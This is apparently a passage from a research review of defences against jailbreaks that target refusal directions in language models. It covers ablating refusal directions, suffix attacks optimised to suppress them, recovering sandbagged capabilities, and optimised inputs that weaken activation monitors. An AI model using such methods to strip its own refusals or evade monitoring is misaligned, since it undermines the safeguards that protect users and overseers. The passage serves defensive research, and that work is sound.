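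Abbas and colleagues found that LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although they had expected it to spread refusal over more. In the LAT model, the two main axes accounted for about 74% of the variation in the difference between harmful and harmless activations, compared with 54% in the original model. A direction computed from the LAT model was also the most effective for attacking all three versions of the model. The study covers a single model, and its attack tests used only harmful requests, so they don't show how the training affected responses to harmless ones.

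A developer who tests a defence of this kind only with the old, borrowed direction may wrongly conclude that the model is safer, because an attacker can measure the model's own direction and use that instead. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a review of safeguards for open models, says more generally that tests of durability are misleading unless researchers derive the attack again from the defended model.

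### Disrupting harmful representations

Circuit breaking, or representation rerouting, trains a model so that the internal states leading to a harmful answer become unusable. The model may start to comply and then produce nonsense. The defence therefore doesn't depend on a refusal signal at the end of the prompt, where activation-based suffix attacks usually measure the model's internal states.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of safeguards for open models, reports that adding LAT to circuit breaking made little difference overall, though it tended to improve resistance to some attacks on the input. In Brugere and colleagues' tests, rerouting at its default settings averaged 0.56, compared with 0.47 for no defence, but it did slightly worse than no defence on three of the eight models. On Qwen 2.5 7B it barely changed the harm scores. On Mistral 7B it reduced harm to 0.011, but only 62%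 of the answers were coherent.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) shows how the choice of attack can affect whether circuit breaking appears to work. The study tried to recover abilities that a model had learned to hide. A fixed edit to the activations recovered 99% of the hidden performance from an ordinary locked model, but −11% (slightly worse than no edit) from one protected by circuit breaking. The paper claims only that circuit breaking defeats fixed edits, and cites earlier work in which attacks optimised separately for each input broke it. A suffix search also optimises for particular requests, so resistance to a fixed edit is weak evidence of resistance to suffixes.

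Similarly, Brugere and colleagues report that rerouting still worked after a weight edit removed a single standard refusal direction, but failed after an attack that removed several directions.

### Does refusal have more than one dimension?

A defence that protects one direction is adequate only if refusal has just one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found many more. They didn't average activations. They used gradients to search for directions that caused refusal when added, stopped it when ablated and otherwise changed the model's behaviour as little as possible. They then extended the search to cones, which contain every mixture of a few basic directions with no negative amounts:

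r = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …, with every a zero or greater

If b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). The researchers found refusal cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although the directions became less reliable as they added dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones.

Different directions may still act on the same mechanism. Ablating one direction doesn't immediately change the component along an orthogonal direction, but it changes the input to later layers, which can then alter that component. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this with pairs of refusal directions. They therefore looked for directions where ablating one left the strength of the others unchanged at every layer. They found several, and on Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more together stopped refusal more effectively than ablating the usual difference-of-means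 direction.

Adversarial suffixes can suppress at least one of these additional directions, so an attacker isn't limited to the standard one. The researchers added a term to GCG's loss that rewarded suppressing the additional direction, and the resulting suffixes greatly reduced it and jailbroke the model 36% of the time. The loss also included the usual affirmative opening, so the jailbreaks can't be attributed to suppressing that direction alone.

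*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes features for harm from features for refusal. It uses sparse autoencoders, which split activations into a large number of more interpretable features. Suppressing the harm features in Gemma 2 2B reduced the refusal features by 48%, compared with 5% when suppressing a random set. The harm features therefore appear to feed into the refusal features, and an attack could interfere with either.

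Refusal has more than one dimension in these models, but Joad and colleagues found that ablating a single direction still suppressed it across the categories and models. They computed that direction from a mixture of all 11 kinds of non-compliance.

### Making the directions back each other up

Coalson and Hong explain this by distinguishing the number of refusal features from how the model combines them. Suppose two entries of an activation measure signs of harm, and a request has the activation (4, 4). One model refuses only if both entries are above 1, and a second refuses if either is. A suffix that changes the activation to (0, 4) gets past the first model but not the second, even though both have two refusal features.

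Their method, fail-closed training, is meant to produce the second kind of model. In each round, the researchers find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing. They remove it together with all the directions from earlier rounds, and train the model to refuse without them. For example, if the first two directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), then (4, 3, 2) becomes (0, 0, 2), and only the third entry is left to learn from. The training also keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones.

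After ten rounds of training, removing all ten directions from Llama 3 8B raised its share of harmful answers from 0 to only 1%. A comparison model was trained with only the newest direction removed in each round. It also learned several directions that could cause refusal, but removing all ten raised its share of harmful answers to 97%. This is good evidence that several directions aren't enough, and that training has to make them work independently.

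Only the first five directions were noticeably active on harmful requests. GCG reduced their activations by 10 to 15%, while AutoDAN and PAIR reduced those of the first two by more than half and those of the other three by less. Coalson and Hong conclude that some directions always remained active enough to cause refusal. But none of these attacks was designed to suppress all five directions, and one that was might reduce their activations further.

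Fail-closed training had the lowest average attack success rate in the comparison, but its lead over LAT was only 0.4 percentage points and not statistically significant. Its advantage in answering harmless prompts was clearer, but may be somewhat exaggerated because the training included 200 other prompts from XSTest, while ReFAT's included 150. Its one large weakness was against FlipAttack, which disguises a request by reordering its words and still succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma 2 9B.

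A simpler way to spread refusal may be to vary the wording of the refusals a model learns from. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, ablation lowered the refusal rate by up to 55 percentage points when the training data had 8 different refusal openings, and by up to 37.5 points when it had 16. These experiments tested ablation, so the effect on suffixes may differ.

### Hiding the direction

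Other defences try to spoil the attacker's measurement. Brugere and colleagues' own method, INSEP, trains the model so that harmful and harmless activations overlap along the line between their averages. It reduces

separability = (difference between the average projections)² / (sum of the two variances)

If the averages are 5 and 2 and each group has a variance of 1, the separability is (5 − 2)²/(1 + 1) = 4.5. Moving the first average to 3 reduces it to 0.5, and the difference of means becomes a poor guide to what the model treats as harmful. Additional training terms preserve the original refusals and ordinary answers. INSEP averaged 0.80 over the eight models, the highest score of any method tested. On Qwen 2.5 7B, it raised needless refusals only from 5.1% to 6.4%.

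INSEP had some advantages in these tests. It trained specifically against prefilling, one of the five attacks, and the attackers' prompts largely overlapped with its training data. Brugere and colleagues also didn't test an attack that uses gradients to find a new direction in the defended model, as Wollschläger and colleagues' method does.

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) edits a model that has already been trained. Its authors object that most other defences need a separate training run for each model. According to Brugere and colleagues, the edit adds a strong false signal, so an attacker who tries to estimate the refusal direction removes the decoy instead and leaves refusal intact. *Fool's Gold* reports that an attacker who accounts for the defence and estimates the direction again can restore the attack's success rate to 0.65.

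An attacker who can no longer use one known direction can therefore measure again, look for a different direction or go back to scoring the model's output, which doesn't require a refusal direction. Spreading refusal at least forces a suffix to suppress several signals with the same few tokens, if the signals really are independent. These papers' main comparisons didn't include an activation-based suffix search such as SSR or ActGCG, so it is still unknown how well the defences would resist one.

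### Safeguards outside the model's refusal

A company that hosts a model can add protections that don't depend on the model refusing. An input classifier checks the request before it reaches the model, and an output classifier checks the answer before it reaches the user. Both classifiers can be separate models with their own weights. Coalson and Hong also mention detectors for anomalous inputs, which could catch suffixes that look like gibberish but should be less effective against readable jailbreaks. Brugere and colleagues add rate limits, monitoring and the ability to withdraw a user's access. Rate limits are particularly relevant to attacks that need many attempts.

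An output classifier has an advantage against suffixes because it can check the answer without taking the suffix as input. A suffix that lowers the chat model's refusal signal then has no direct effect on the classifier, so the attacker has to get a harmful answer that the classifier doesn't flag. An input classifier does process the suffix, but a suffix optimised on one model often fails on another.

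Suppose a suffix gets harmful answers to 10% of requests and the output classifier misses 20% of harmful answers. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, 2% of requests lead to a harmful answer that reaches the user. If the classifier tends to miss the kind of answers that the suffix produces, the figure could be as high as 10%. Classifiers also block some harmless answers, in addition to any that the model needlessly refuses.

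A monitor can also use the chat model's own activations as input. Yeo and colleagues found that refusal features helped linear probes detect adversarial prompts unlike those in the probes' training data. However, optimised inputs can make activation monitors less effective, so these monitors are not a fully independent safeguard.

Anyone who downloads a model can run it without these external checks. For open models, *Deep Ignorance* proposes filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data. A suffix that stops the model refusing can't extract knowledge the model never acquired, though legitimate users can't get that knowledge from the model either. *Fool's Gold* also assumes that attackers will succeed in removing refusal, and changes what the model produces afterwards.
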